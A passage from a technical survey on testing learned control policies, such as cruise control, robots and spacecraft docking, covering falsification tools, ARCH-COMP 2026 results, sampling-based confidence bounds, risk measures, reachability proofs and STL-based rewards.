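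Song and colleagues conclude that existing methods are not effective enough for learned controllers, but their results show that no method was consistently reliable for hand-designed controllers either. For example, CMA-ES never found a failure in the standard wind-turbine controller, although Nelder–Mead found one in all 30 trials.

### Searching a cheaper copy

Later work has tried to make each test faster. Shi and colleagues note that neural-network controllers can take 4 to 50 times as long to run as simple linear ones. Their 2024 tool, Synthify, first builds a short program from one or a few linear controllers to imitate the policy, and then searches for unsafe behaviour using this program instead of the policy.

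Synthify is also designed for systems that must meet several requirements at once. In one self-driving system, the car's heading must stay within 90 degrees and its distance from the centre of the road below 2 m. If one requirement is easier to break, an ordinary search keeps finding violations of that one instead of the other. Synthify works on one requirement at a time. It usually picks the most promising one, but with a small fixed probability it picks at random.

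Shi and colleagues report that, on eight systems, Synthify's success rate was 83.5 per cent higher than that of PSY-TaLiRo, an established search toolbox, for the same number of trials. Synthify also found its first violation 12.8 times as fast. However, it searches a copy of the policy, which can fail where the real policy does not, so a violation counts only if the real policy reproduces it.

Other tools copy the whole system, including the car and its surroundings. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) describes FlexiFal, which can use a decision tree for this. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. The program runs random simulations, scores them and fits the tree to the scores. It then finds the group of inputs with a negative predicted score or, if there is none, the group whose predicted score is closest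 to zero. The questions that lead to this group describe a region of inputs, and the program runs new random simulations inside it. If none is a violation, it adds them to the data and fits the tree again.

For the cruise controller, the tree might show that scores are lowest when the car ahead brakes at more than 5.8 m/s² and the initial gap is under 32 m. An engineer can interpret this rule more easily than a list of failing inputs.

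FlexiFal can also train a neural network to predict the system's state from its starting point, its inputs and the time. It then uses algorithms for finding adversarial inputs to search for candidate failures, checks each one on the original model and excludes the false ones from further search. For an adaptive cruise control model, generating the 6.5 million entries of training data took 98 s and training took about half an hour. This version handles only requirements that the system never enters an unsafe state, while the tree works with any STL formula.

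A newer method, FalConN, learns how the system moves. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, write the rate of change of the state x, given an input u, as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f_{\text{known}}(x,u,t) + f_{\text{learned}}(x,u,t)$$

The known part contains whatever physics the engineers can supply, and a neural network learns the rest from recorded runs. The program then approximates the learned equation with an ordinary formula, which numerical solvers can handle quickly. A solver computes the input with the lowest score on this model, and the program tests that input on the real system. If the requirement still holds, the program adds the new run to the data and retrains the network from scratch.

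Kötz and colleagues report that, on problems from the 2024 competition, FalConN needs orders of magnitude fewer experiments than searches that don't model the system's motion. This matters most when each experiment takes hours or involves a physical vehicle. When a simulation takes a fraction of a second, the repeated training could take more time than it saves.

### The smallest change that causes a violation

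The searches described so far vary the car's surroundings or its starting point, but not the car itself. The real car may differ from the simulated one, for example because its brakes have worn. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, look for the smallest change to the system that makes a policy violate its requirement. They argue that small differences from the simulator are the most likely to occur in practice.

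In the cruise-control example, a car ahead that brakes at 6 m/s² causes no violation, and the score is +1.6 m. But if the car behind could brake at only 4.7 m/s² instead of 5 m/s², a 6 per cent reduction, the smallest gap would be 4.5 m and the score would be −0.5 m, which is a violation.

The search has two layers. The upper layer proposes a change to the system, such as weaker brakes or more sensitive steering. For each change, the lower layer runs an ordinary falsification search for the worst score. The upper layer uses the result to look for a smaller change that still causes a violation. Zhang and colleagues allowed 100 changes with 100 simulations each. They compared this with a single search of 10,000 simulations that minimised a combination of the score and the size of the change.

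The combined search does badly near the boundary between safe and unsafe systems, because it can rank a large change with a severe violation above a small change with a slight one. On a simulated lunar lander, it found no violations, while the two-layer search found 74 over three runs. On the four systems where both methods worked, the two-layer search found a smaller violating change each time. The difference ranged from about 1 per cent for a water tank to 29 per cent for a car driving in a circle. With only three runs per method, the smallest of these differences could be due to chance.

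### Results from the 2026 competition

Eight tools took part in the 2026 round of ARCH-COMP. The standard rules give each tool ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial, but budgets varied. CRLFal stopped at 100 simulations, and ConBO-LS, a Bayesian search method from PSY-TaLiRo, had to divide its 1,500 among all the requirements for a model. The organisers did not name a winner.

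The neural-network controller for the levitating magnet is the best test of searches on a learned controller. In one input format, the reference position takes three constant values between 1 and 3 during the 40 s run, so the search has to choose only three numbers. Every method in the table found a violation in all ten trials:

| Method | How it chooses tests | Mean number of simulations |
|---|---|---|
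| Random search | at random | 277 |
| GLLMPro | proposals from a language model | 158 |
| Part-X | divides up the input space | 146 |
| ARIsTEO | searches a cheaper copy of the system | 129 |
| ForeSee | works on parts of the formula | 127 |
| ConBO-LS | Bayesian optimisation | 76 |
| ATheNA | score combined with an engineer's hint | 53 |

On this problem, all the guided methods beat random search, though the independent checker did not confirm the results of ARIsTEO or ATheNA. ATheNA's low figure also depended heavily on a hint from its team, who studied the model beforehand and directed the search to lower the reference position at 20 s. This hint made up 80 per cent of the quantity that the search minimised.

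In the other format, where each team chose how to describe the reference signal, random search needed 39 simulations on average, fewer than ForeSee (73), ATheNA (198) or ConBO-LS (367). ARIsTEO succeeded in three of its ten trials. A tester should therefore always run a random search as well, because otherwise they cannot tell whether the optimiser is helping.

A second version of the magnet problem raises the relative part of the tolerance from 3 to 4 per cent. This makes the requirement less strict and violations harder to find. In the three-value format, GLLMPro still succeeded in all ten trials, but ForeSee succeeded in five and ConBO-LS in none. ConBO-LS had been among the fastest on the original version, so a method's good results on one requirement are weak evidence that it will do well on another, even for the same controller.

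GLLMPro, a new entrant, generates tests with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025 version). The prompt contains the requirement, a description of the inputs and the scores of earlier tests. The model returns up to eight new tests at a time, and the program discards invalid or repeated ones. Random search never broke the speed limit of 120, but GLLMPro broke it with its first simulation in every trial, presumably because a language model can work out that a car goes fastest with full throttle and no braking. GLLMPro was less reliable when the answer was not obvious. On one requirement for the line of five cars, it succeeded in seven of ten trials, while random search succeeded in all ten. The model may also have seen solutions in training, because the competition problems have been public for years and the prompts kept the original signal names.

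The other new entrant, CRLFal, trains a reinforcement-learning agent to choose inputs, step by step, that make another system fail. The agent's reward comes from causation monitoring, so it gets feedback during a run instead of waiting for the final score. It made the system break the speed limit in all ten trials, after an average of 31 simulations. The reported results for CRLFal cover the gearbox and the five cars but not the magnet, so its value for testing neural-network controllers is still unknown.

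FlexiFal needs many simulations to gather enough data for its decision tree. On one of the five-car requirements, it took 450 simulations, compared with 37 for random search. The extra data helped when every gap between neighbouring cars had to stay above 7.5 for 50 s. FlexiFal broke this requirement in all ten trials, with an average of 1,100 simulations, while random search broke it in six.

### How a search goes wrong

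The score can't guide a search between inputs that all give the same score. Suppose a drive starts with a gap of 8 m, just after another car has cut in, and the policy drops back. The smallest gap is then the first reading, and Requirement 1 scores +3 m whether the car ahead brakes gently or not at all. The optimiser can't use this score to identify which test came closer to causing unsafe behaviour. Leaving the first few seconds out of the search's objective may help, as long as the final assessment still uses the full requirement.

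Zhang and colleagues changed the steering and speed response of a simulated car and found that two changes of similar size had nearly equal worst-case scores, 0.130 and 0.125. But the first altered the car's path much more, with a similarity to the original path of 0.900, compared with 0.995 for the second. When the upper layer of their search also used this similarity as a guide, it found more violations on five of six systems and smaller violating changes on four. For adaptive cruise control, it found 110 violations instead of 43, but the smallest violating change was larger than without the similarity measure.

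Masking between signals with different units can also mislead a search, which is why ForeSee uses QB-robustness.

Sudden jumps in the score cause a different problem. Suppose the cruise-control policy has an emergency mode that brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 5 m/s² whenever the car ahead brakes at 6.4 m/s² or more. The same search now gives:

| Braking of the car ahead (m/s²) | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
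|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (m) | +16.6 | +10.0 | −1.3 | +11.0 | +1.0 |

Violations occur only between about 6.2 and 6.4 m/s². The straight-line search moves from 5.0 to 6.5, skipping this range, and gets a higher score than at 5.0. Testing the hardest possible braking doesn't reveal the failure either. Part-X is designed for such cases. It divides the input space into regions and fits a separate statistical model in each, so the score only has to change smoothly within a region.

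Some violations come from inputs that could never occur. The competition's gearbox model, for instance, allows full throttle and full braking at the same time. An optimiser will select such inputs if they lower the score. The tester should set limits on the inputs before the search, for example on how quickly a car's acceleration can change, and examine every failure afterwards. The tester should discard a failure only for a physical reason, because other drivers can behave strangely without doing anything impossible.

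The simulator can be wrong too. An optimiser may find conditions where the tyre model is inaccurate and produce a crash that no real car would have. Rerunning the failure with a smaller time step, or in a second simulator, exposes some of these errors. Errors that hide real failures are harder to notice. If the simulator overestimates braking, for example, a real crash may never appear in simulation, so there is no failing run to replay. Tolerance falsification helps here if the tester thinks to vary the braking performance.

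### When a search finds nothing

In the 2026 competition, no tool that reported results on the steam condenser, whose controller is a recurrent neural network, found a violation. In 2022, Song and colleagues also found no violations by three condenser policies trained by reinforcement learning, using four methods and up to 36,000 simulations per policy. With the condenser's hand-designed controller, the first simulation of every trial produced a violation.

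This is encouraging, but it applies only to the inputs the search could choose. In the competition, the condenser's input could vary only from 3.99 to 4.01, so the results don't cover an input of 4.1.

Thousands of tests can miss a failure, even within the permitted range. In the 2022 experiments, simulated annealing and the adaptive-restart method each ran for 30 trials of 300 simulations on a learned fuel controller, and neither found a violation in the combined 18,000 simulations. Nelder–Mead found one in every trial, after about seven simulations on average.

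Even when a search finds no violation, Part-X estimates what share of the possible inputs would cause one, with lower and upper bounds at 95 per cent confidence. For the steam condenser, both bounds are zero in the free input format. In the format with 20 fixed segments, the lower bound is zero and the upper bound is 0.0027 per cent.

Other results from the same competition show that an upper bound of zero doesn't prove safety. Part-X also gave an upper bound of zero for the requirement that the last two of the five cars regularly keep at least 8 units apart for 5 s, but CRLFal and ForeSee each found violations in eight of ten trials, which the checker confirmed. For the requirement that all the gaps stay above 7.5, Part-X itself found violations in all ten trials with fixed segments and still reported an upper bound of zero. The failing regions are probably too small for its statistical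 models to detect. The bounds also describe a share of the input space, which differs from the chance of a failure on the road because inputs are not evenly distributed in real traffic.

A tester who finds no violation should therefore report the requirement, the simulator, the permitted inputs, the control points, the search methods and the number of simulations. A statement such as "CMA-ES and random search found no violation in 15,000 simulations each, with the car ahead braking at up to 8 m/s²" is accurate and lets someone else continue the search. A single confirmed violation shows that the policy does not always meet the requirement in that simulator, however many other runs it has passed.

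## From scored runs to a claim about the policy

A falsification search can show that a policy fails, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. To estimate how often it fails, a tester draws the starting conditions and traffic at random, in proportions that match the intended use, and scores every run. The initial gap, the driver ahead and the sensor noise vary between runs, so the policy has a distribution of scores, and the tester has to make a claim about that distribution from a sample. The conformal bounds in runtime monitors each cover only the error in predicting a single run.

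### Summarising many scores

Three made-up cruise-control policies each have ten scores on Requirement 1. Policy A scores +2 m nine times and −5 m once. Policy B scores +0.5 m every time. Policy C scores +2 m nine times and −0.5 m once.

| Summary | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rate | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Mean (m) | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Minimum (m) | −5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Score that at least 80% of runs reach (m) | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
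| Average of the worst 20% of runs (m) | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Policy A has a higher mean score than policy B, even though A hits the car ahead in one drive out of ten and B never comes closer than 5.5 m. A scores 1.5 m higher than B in each of the other nine drives, and together these gains outweigh the 5.5 m it loses to B in the drive with the collision.

The satisfaction rate avoids this but can't distinguish A's crash from C's slightly short gap. The minimum score can, but it depends on a single run and tends to fall as the tester adds runs, so minimums from 10 and 1,000 runs are not comparable.

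The fourth row, a quantile, is stable and easy to interpret, but it ignores the scores below the chosen level, so A and C look equally good. The tail average in the last row includes those scores, but it can be positive even when some runs failed, as it is for C (+0.75 m). Of the five summaries, only the satisfaction rate measures how often the policy breaks its requirement. The tail average is a useful second number for how bad the worst runs are.

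### How many runs without a violation are enough

Suppose a policy violates its requirement in a share p of all drives. A random drive then passes with probability 1 − p, and N independent drives all pass with probability

$$(1-p)^N$$

If the violation rate p is more than 1 per cent, the probability of completing N drives without a violation is less than 0.99 to the power N. For N = 299, this bound is 0.0495, just under 5 per cent. A tester who sees 299 drives without a violation can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the violation rate is at most 1 per cent.

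To find N for another limit p and an accepted chance of error δ, divide the logarithm of δ by the logarithm of 1 − p and round up:

| Claimed violation rate, at most | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At 95 per cent confidence, the number of runs needed is about 3 divided by the rate. This number doesn't depend on the size of the neural network or on how many quantities vary between runs.

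The confidence level describes the test rather than the particular policy. If a tester applied the 299-run test to many policies that all fail too often, fewer than 5 per cent of them would pass. A policy that has passed is not necessarily 95 per cent likely to be good, because that probability also depends on what share of the policies tested were good to begin with.

The length of a run also matters. An hour contains about 514 seven-second drives, so a violation rate of 1 per cent per drive would mean about five violations an hour. To claim at most one violation per 1,000 hours, a tester needs about 3,000 hours of driving without a violation, assuming that violations occur independently and at a constant rate.

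### A guarantee for the lowest score

The same argument gives a lower bound on most of the scores. Consider the worst 1 per cent of all the drives the policy could make. The chance that none of 299 random drives falls in this group is again less than 5 per cent. If at least one does, no more than 1 per cent of all drives can score below the lowest score in the sample. So if the lowest of 299 scores is +0.7 m, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of drives score +0.7 m or more. Those scores would stay positive even with a radar error of 0.5 m.

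*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (Krasowski, Akella and colleagues, 2022) applies this result to a mobile robot that must reach a goal and must turn away in a prescribed direction whenever a collision seems possible within a second. A hand-designed controller steers the robot, and a learned policy may make small changes to its commands. The researchers first tested the hand-designed controller with random changes of the permitted size. They tested again after training the policy, because a trained policy chooses its changes to earn reward and may pick combinations that random changes rarely produce.

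In 50 runs of the learned policy, the lowest score was 0.221. Since 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ is 0.923, this gives 92.3 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of runs would score 0.221 or more. Nine more runs would have given 95 per cent confidence. The score is −1 for every violation and otherwise measures how far and how quickly the robot got towards its goal, so 0.221 is not a safety margin. The guarantee also assumes that starting states are drawn uniformly from the permitted range, which may not be how they occur in use.

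### When some runs fail

With k violations in N runs, the tester can compute an exact binomial interval for the violation rate, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper end is the rate p at which k or fewer violations would have a probability of only 2.5 per cent:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{N-i} = 0.025$$

The lower end is the rate at which k or more violations would have a probability of 2.5 per cent. For 3 violations in 500 drives, the observed rate is 0.6 per cent and the interval runs from 0.12 to 1.74 per cent, so the result does not support a claim that the rate is below 1 per cent. With no violations in 299 drives, the upper end is 1.2 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a one-sided 95 per cent bound, because the two-sided interval allows only 2.5 per cent for errors in each direction.

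If only the upper limit matters, the tester can decide before the test how many violations to allow. These numbers of runs support the claim "at most 1 per cent" with 95 per cent confidence:

| Violations allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs needed | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |

Adding 174 runs when one of the first 299 fails, and then using the second column, gives a bad policy two chances to pass. If its violation rate is exactly 1 per cent, it has a 5.0 per cent chance of passing at the first stage and a 2.6 per cent chance of passing only at the second, so the chance of a wrong claim rises to 7.6 per cent.

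For an implication, N should exclude runs that pass vacuously. If the gap drops below 15 m in the first 4 s of 212 out of 500 drives, and the car recovers in time in all 212, the interval runs from 0 to 1.7 per cent. Counting all 500 drives would lower the upper end to 0.7 per cent, but the interval would then describe how often the rule is broken in traffic of this kind, including drives in which the rule was never triggered.

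### Risk measures

Researchers in finance call the quantile the value at risk and the tail average the conditional value at risk. Both usually describe a cost, for which high numbers are bad, so work on STL applies them to the negated score, Z = −ρ. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) introduced the name "STL robustness risk" for the result and gave a method for estimating the value at risk from data. Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, added the conditional value at risk. For a level β, such as 0.85, the definitions are

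$$\text{VaR}_\beta(Z) = \inf\{\alpha : P(Z \le \alpha) \ge \beta\}$$

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(Z) = \inf_\alpha\Big(\alpha + \frac{E[\max(Z-\alpha,0)]}{1-\beta}\Big)$$

If a run's cost is its robustness score with the sign reversed, the value at risk at 0.85 is the smallest cost that at least 85 per cent of runs do not exceed. The conditional value at risk at the same level is the average cost in the worst 15 per cent of runs. If the value at risk is −0.2, then at least 85 per cent of runs have a robustness score of +0.2 or more.

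A sample gives only an estimate of these values, so Lindemann and colleagues add an allowance. For the value at risk, they shift the level by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where δ is the accepted chance of error. With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.01, the shift is 5.1 percentage points. To bound the score that 85 per cent of all runs reach, they therefore use the score that about 90 per cent of the sampled runs reached.

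The paper compares four neural-network lane-keeping controllers on a double left turn in the CARLA simulator. Each controller drove 1,000 times from random starting positions, with random steering errors, and had to keep the car within 2.25 m of the planned path. The two best controllers both used the car's full state. One was trained by imitation and the other used a learned safety condition called a control barrier function, the same two types as in the CARLA test of runtime monitors. The table gives scores in metres, with the paper's sign reversed so that higher is better. The means and tail averages are the paper's figures with its allowances for sampling error removed.

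| | Imitation | Barrier function |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that met the requirement | 97.5% | 86.3% |
| Mean score | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Score that 85% of runs reach | 0.168 to 0.258 | −0.135 to 0.125 |
| Average of the worst 15% | 0.09 | −0.29 |

The barrier-function controller has a better mean score than the imitation controller but fails more than five times as often. Lindemann and colleagues prefer the imitation controller for this requirement because the barrier-function controller has a long tail of bad runs. They suspected that the start of the drive caused these bad runs. The results for a second requirement, which counts only what happens after 10 s, supported this. The barrier-function controller met that requirement in all 1,000 runs and scored better than the imitation controller throughout.

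The sampling bounds were much less useful for the tail average than for the quantile. For the imitation controller, the bounds on the tail average were wider than the range of possible scores, so they gave no information. Lindemann and colleagues also report upper bounds for the value at risk at a level of 0.95, but these are better treated as estimates. With 1,000 runs, their formula adds 5.1 points to 95 per cent, which takes it over 100 per cent, so the formula needs at least 1,060 runs to give a finite bound. The binomial method needs less data here. With 1,000 runs and the same confidence, roughly the 34th lowest score is a valid bound for the score that 95 per cent of runs reach.

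### ROVER: scoring a policy for a regulator

*ROVER*, the method in which a regulator judges a robot policy from recorded runs alone, uses three numbers to summarise the policy's scores on one requirement:

- The total robustness value (TRV) is the sum of the scores.
- The largest robustness value (LRV) is, despite its name, the lowest score.
- The average violation robustness value (AVRV) is the mean score of the runs that failed.

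The published TRVs must be averages, not sums. On one requirement, a policy passed 99 of 100 runs and scored −19 in the other. Its TRV is 0.8, which is exactly the mean if every successful run scored +1.

The paper gives three example rules for turning these numbers into advice. If all three numbers are near zero, the regulator recommends nothing. If all three are strongly negative, the policy needs improvement. If the LRV is far below the AVRV, the policy has rare but severe failures, and its designers should study unusual situations. The regulator can also weight the requirements by importance and combine them into one safety score.

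*ROVER*'s experiments use two policies trained with PPO, one that drives in the video game *Mario Kart* and one that steers a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in simulation. After the first evaluation, the designers changed the reward and trained the policies further. Each evaluation used 100 runs:

| Requirement | Runs that passed, before and after | Lowest score, before and after | Mean of failed runs, before and after |
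|---|---|---|---|
| Game: stay below 90 km/h | 30%, 83% | −12, −10 | −11.45, −5.25 |
| Game: return to the track within 60 steps | 8%, 99% | −19, −19 | −19, −19 |
| Game: don't accelerate in a sharp turn | 87%, 95% | −2.14, −2.14 | −1.56, −2.13 |
| Robot: end sharp turns within 50 steps | 9%, 36% | −0.03, −0.03 | −0.01, −0.01 |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18%, 54% | −1.66, −0.88 | −0.48, −0.31 |
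| Robot: move away from obstacles within 50 steps | 45%, 67% | −0.23, −0.22 | −0.14, −0.13 |

The satisfaction rate rose for all six requirements, by 39.5 percentage points on average. The paper reports 43.8, apparently because it lists the gain for sharp turns as 53 points when its own figures show 27.

The track requirement shows a weakness in the third rule. After retraining, one run in 100 failed, with a score of −19. The rule should flag a rare, severe failure like this, but it does not apply when only one run fails, because the lowest score then equals the mean of the failed runs. One failure in 100 runs also does not show that the problem is nearly solved, since the exact interval for the violation rate extends to 5.4 per cent.

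The mean score of the failed runs can also get worse while the policy gets better. For acceleration in sharp turns, it fell from −1.56 to −2.13 as failures dropped from 13 to 5, which could happen if retraining mainly removed the mild failures. A tail average over a fixed share of runs avoids this problem because the number of runs in it stays the same.

*ROVER* warns that scores from different formulas have no common scale. A score of −0.03 comes from a limit on turning rate, while −19 presumably comes from a numerical code for the surface under the car. The regulator therefore interprets each requirement separately and uses different severity bands for the two systems. A violation counts as severe below −10 in the game and below −0.5 for the robot. The combined safety score is hard to reconcile with this warning because it adds these scores across requirements. Its weights would have to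 correct for differences in units as well as reflect the importance of each requirement.

The procedure does not try to cover all situations or to find rare events. In the game, all 100 runs used the same track and conditions and differed only in the policy's random choices, so they provide no evidence about other tracks.

### Proofs that cover every run

Reachability analysis calculates bounds on all runs of a model instead of sampling some of them. It starts from a set of states, such as all gaps from 30 to 32 m combined with all closing speeds from 4 to 5 m/s. A program bounds the actions the neural network could choose from these states, and then the states the car could be in one control period later. For example, if the network can't affect the gap in the first second, the gap after that second is between 25 and 28 m. The program repeats the calculation for each control period until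 it reaches the formula's horizon.

The computed sets contain every state the model can reach, but usually also some that it can't. If no set contains a gap under 5 m, Requirement 1 holds for every starting state in the initial set, and the smallest gap in any of the sets gives a lower bound on the score. If a set contains a shorter gap, the policy may be unsafe or the bounds may be too loose. Dividing the initial set into smaller pieces tightens the bounds but takes longer.

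Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools of this kind on 12 problems with neural-network controllers. These results come from a different category of the competition than the falsification results. The table shows some of them, with computing times in seconds:

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | proved (3.2) | proved (2.9) | proved (0.1) | proved (0.5) |
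| Robot navigation, standard training | proved (412) | proved (135) | no result | not proved |
| Robot navigation, training on sets of states | proved (2.3) | proved (22) | proved (33) | proved (7.6) |
| Single pendulum | proved (4.1) | proved (0.6) | violation | proved (4.1) |
| Spacecraft docking | undecided | no result | no result | undecided |

In the cruise-control problem, the gap must stay above 10 m plus the distance the car covers in 1.4 s. The proof covers every starting state in the permitted ranges, which no number of test drives could do. But the car ahead always brakes the same way, with a commanded deceleration of 2 m/s² for 5 s, so the proof doesn't apply if it brakes at 6 m/s². The gap also starts at 79 m or more, when only about 52 m is required.

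The controllers for robot navigation and spacecraft docking were trained with reinforcement learning. For navigation, one controller had ordinary training on single states and the other learned from whole sets of states. CORA verified the set-trained controller in 2.3 s, compared with nearly seven minutes for the other. How a policy is trained can therefore determine whether it can be proved safe in a reasonable time.

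In the docking problem, which remains unsolved, the spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. Simulations suggest that the policy complies, but the computed sets of reachable states grow too large to confirm it. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only after halving the range of initial speeds. CORA verified a cart-pole controller only after shrinking each of the four starting ranges to 40 per cent of its width, which leaves 2.6 per cent of the original volume.

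The pendulum results show how much a proof depends on the model. The controller is supposed to update its command every 0.05 s, and three tools proved that it meets its requirement. The fourth, immrax, can only handle a controller that updates its command continuously, and in that model the controller fails the requirement. Both results can be correct because they describe different systems.

The networks in the competition have at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. A policy that drives from camera images has far more of both, so its testers have to rely on sampling. When a network is small enough, testers can use a proof for the conditions that have a good model and sampling for the rest.

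### What voids a claim

A sampling guarantee applies only to the conditions from which the tester drew the runs. Suppose a policy violates its requirement in 0.1 per cent of drives on dry roads and 5 per cent in rain. If 2 per cent of the test drives are in rain, the overall violation rate is about 0.2 per cent. In a region where it rains during 30 per cent of drives, the rate is about 1.6 per cent. A tester who measured the dry and wet rates separately could weight them by how often it rains in any given region. The guarantee also requires that the sample contain no runs from a falsification search.

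The runs must also be independent. Cutting five one-hour drives into 300 one-minute pieces does not give 300 independent runs, because the weather, the road and much of the traffic stay the same throughout each drive. In the worst case, the pieces count as only five runs, and five clean runs rule out only violation rates above 45 per cent. If the policy and the simulator are both deterministic, every run from the same start is identical, so repeating it adds no evidence.

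The tester must fix the requirement before seeing the results. In the CARLA study, one controller looks safer if the requirement covers the whole drive and the other looks safer if it starts at 10 s, so a developer who chose the requirement afterwards could favour either one. The lowest-score guarantee does let the tester report a limit taken from the results, because the rule for choosing that limit is fixed in advance. If the smallest gap in 299 drives is 4.8 m, the tester can't lower the required gap to 4.8 m and report a pass, but can report with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of drives keep a gap of 4.8 m or more.

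Selecting the policy after the runs causes the same problem. Training usually produces many versions of a policy. If 20 versions each have a violation rate of 1 per cent and the tester runs 299 separate drives with each, the chance that at least one version passes without a violation is 64 per cent. The version that passes needs a fresh set of runs, as does any retrained policy.

Finally, the simulator may be wrong. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, show how to allow for this. If the real and the simulated trajectory never differ by more than Δ at any moment, in any run, then

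$$R(-\rho_{\text{real}}) \le R(-\rho_{\text{simulated}}) + \Delta$$

R can be the value at risk, the conditional value at risk or the mean. The formula assumes that a change of 1 m in the trajectory changes the margin by at most 1 m, as in Requirement 1. If 99 per cent of simulated drives score at least +0.7 m and Δ is 0.4 m, 99 per cent of real drives score at least +0.3 m.

Δ is hard to find. One method starts from limits on how strongly the car and the network react to small differences, and adds up the error step by step. If the error grows by 10 per cent at each step and each step adds a centimetre, the bound reaches 11.6 m after 50 steps, which is too large to be useful for a 5 m gap. Controllers that make disturbances die out allow a much smaller bound. Otherwise Δ has to come from data, by running both systems with the same starting state and the same random events. This can work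 between two simulators, but nobody can repeat the same gusts and traffic on a real road.

Comparisons between policies need a larger allowance for error, because the error can raise one policy's score and lower the other's. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that a ranking carries over to the real system if the two risks differ by at least 2Δ. In the CARLA study, the two controllers' bounds on the score that 85 per cent of runs reach differ by 0.043 m. Their ranking is therefore certain to hold for a real car only if the simulated position is accurate to about 2 cm.

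### A template for reporting results

A reader should be able to repeat the test from the report and see which conditions it leaves out. The entries below describe a made-up test of a cruise-control policy:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Requirement 1 violated in 3 of 500 drives (0.6%; exact 95% interval 0.12 to 1.74%) |
| Policy | Version 3.2, unchanged during the test, without a monitor or backup controller |
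| Requirement | Gap of at least 5 m at all times from 0 to 7 s, fixed before the test |
| Conditions | Dry motorway; initial gaps, speeds and braking of the car ahead drawn from recorded traffic |
| Simulator | Name, version and time step; gaps within 0.4 m of those in 40 drives on a test track |
| Runs | 500 drives of 7 s, number fixed in advance, a new random seed for each, none excluded |
| Scoring | Standard score, ten readings per second, straight lines between readings, verdicts confirmed by a second program |
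| Low scores | Lowest −1.4 m; average of the worst 5% of drives +0.6 m; six drives within 0.4 m of zero |
| Lowest-score guarantee | With 95% confidence, at least 99.4% of such drives score −1.4 m or more |
| Requirement 2 | Put to the test in 212 drives, no violations (exact 95% interval 0 to 1.7%) |
| Searches | CMA-ES and random search, 15,000 simulations each; violations found when the car ahead brakes at more than 6.2 m/s² |
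| Not covered | Rain, vehicles cutting in, distance to the car behind |

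## Judging a policy that was trained on the score

Researchers use the robustness score as a training reward as well as a measurement after training. The algorithm then searches for a policy whose runs score well on the STL formula, and testers often judge that policy with the same formula.

### Turning the score into a reward

Standard reinforcement-learning methods assume that each reward depends only on the current state and action, which is part of the Markov property. The robustness score breaks this assumption. For example, a rule may require that a gap under 15 m be back to 15 m within 3 s. At a gap of 12 m, the car has three seconds left if the gap has just dropped below 15 m, but one second if it dropped two seconds ago. The radar reading is the same in both cases, but the car needs to brake differently.

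The score is also not final until the formula's horizon, and the algorithm then has to work out which of perhaps hundreds of actions produced it. The score often depends on a single moment in the run, so improvements at other moments don't raise it, an effect researchers call shadowing.

The simplest reward is the score of the whole run, given at the end. Xiao Li, Cristian-Ioan Vasile and Calin Belta used this approach in 2017 with a related logic that has no clock times. This reward agrees exactly with the formula, but the learning algorithm gets only one number per run.

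A second construction pays a score at every step. Tang and colleagues credit Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2019) with rewarding each state by the score of a partial run that ends there. The policy still needs to know what happened earlier in that stretch. Derya Aksaray and her co-authors had dealt with this in 2016 by giving the learner the recent states along with the current one. If the stretch lasts u seconds and the readings are Δt apart, the learner needs this many states:

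$$k = \lceil u/\Delta t \rceil + 1$$

With a 7 s horizon and ten readings a second, k is 71. If each state consists of the gap and the two cars' speeds, the network has 213 inputs. A requirement with a one-minute horizon would need 1,803.

Rewarding the policy at every step also means that good moments can again outweigh a bad one, because the algorithm maximises the sum of the rewards. Suppose the reward at each of eight readings is the gap minus the required 5 m. A car that keeps a 20 m gap but drops to 4 m once gets a total of 7 × 15 − 1 = 104, while a car that always keeps 10 m gets 8 × 5 = 40. Training therefore favours the first car's behaviour, although only the second car meets Requirement 1.

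The third construction adds a compact memory of progress through the formula, such as a timer that starts when the gap becomes too short.

### Five scores compared as rewards

Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, tested which score makes the best reward. The article adds experiments to their 2022 preprint, *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning*, and has the same main results. They trained policies for six simulated robots with the SAC algorithm, using the score of the most recent window as the reward at each step.

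Most of the formulas combine progress with safety. Hopper, the one-legged robot, has to exceed a forward speed of 0.5 m/s at least once within 15 steps. It also has to keep its height above 0.7 m and its tilt below 1 radian for 20 steps.

Four of the scores already existed: the standard score, the arithmetic-geometric mean, the smooth minimum, and a weighted average called SoftMax. The fifth, SSS, is Singh and Saha's own. For "and" and "always" it is

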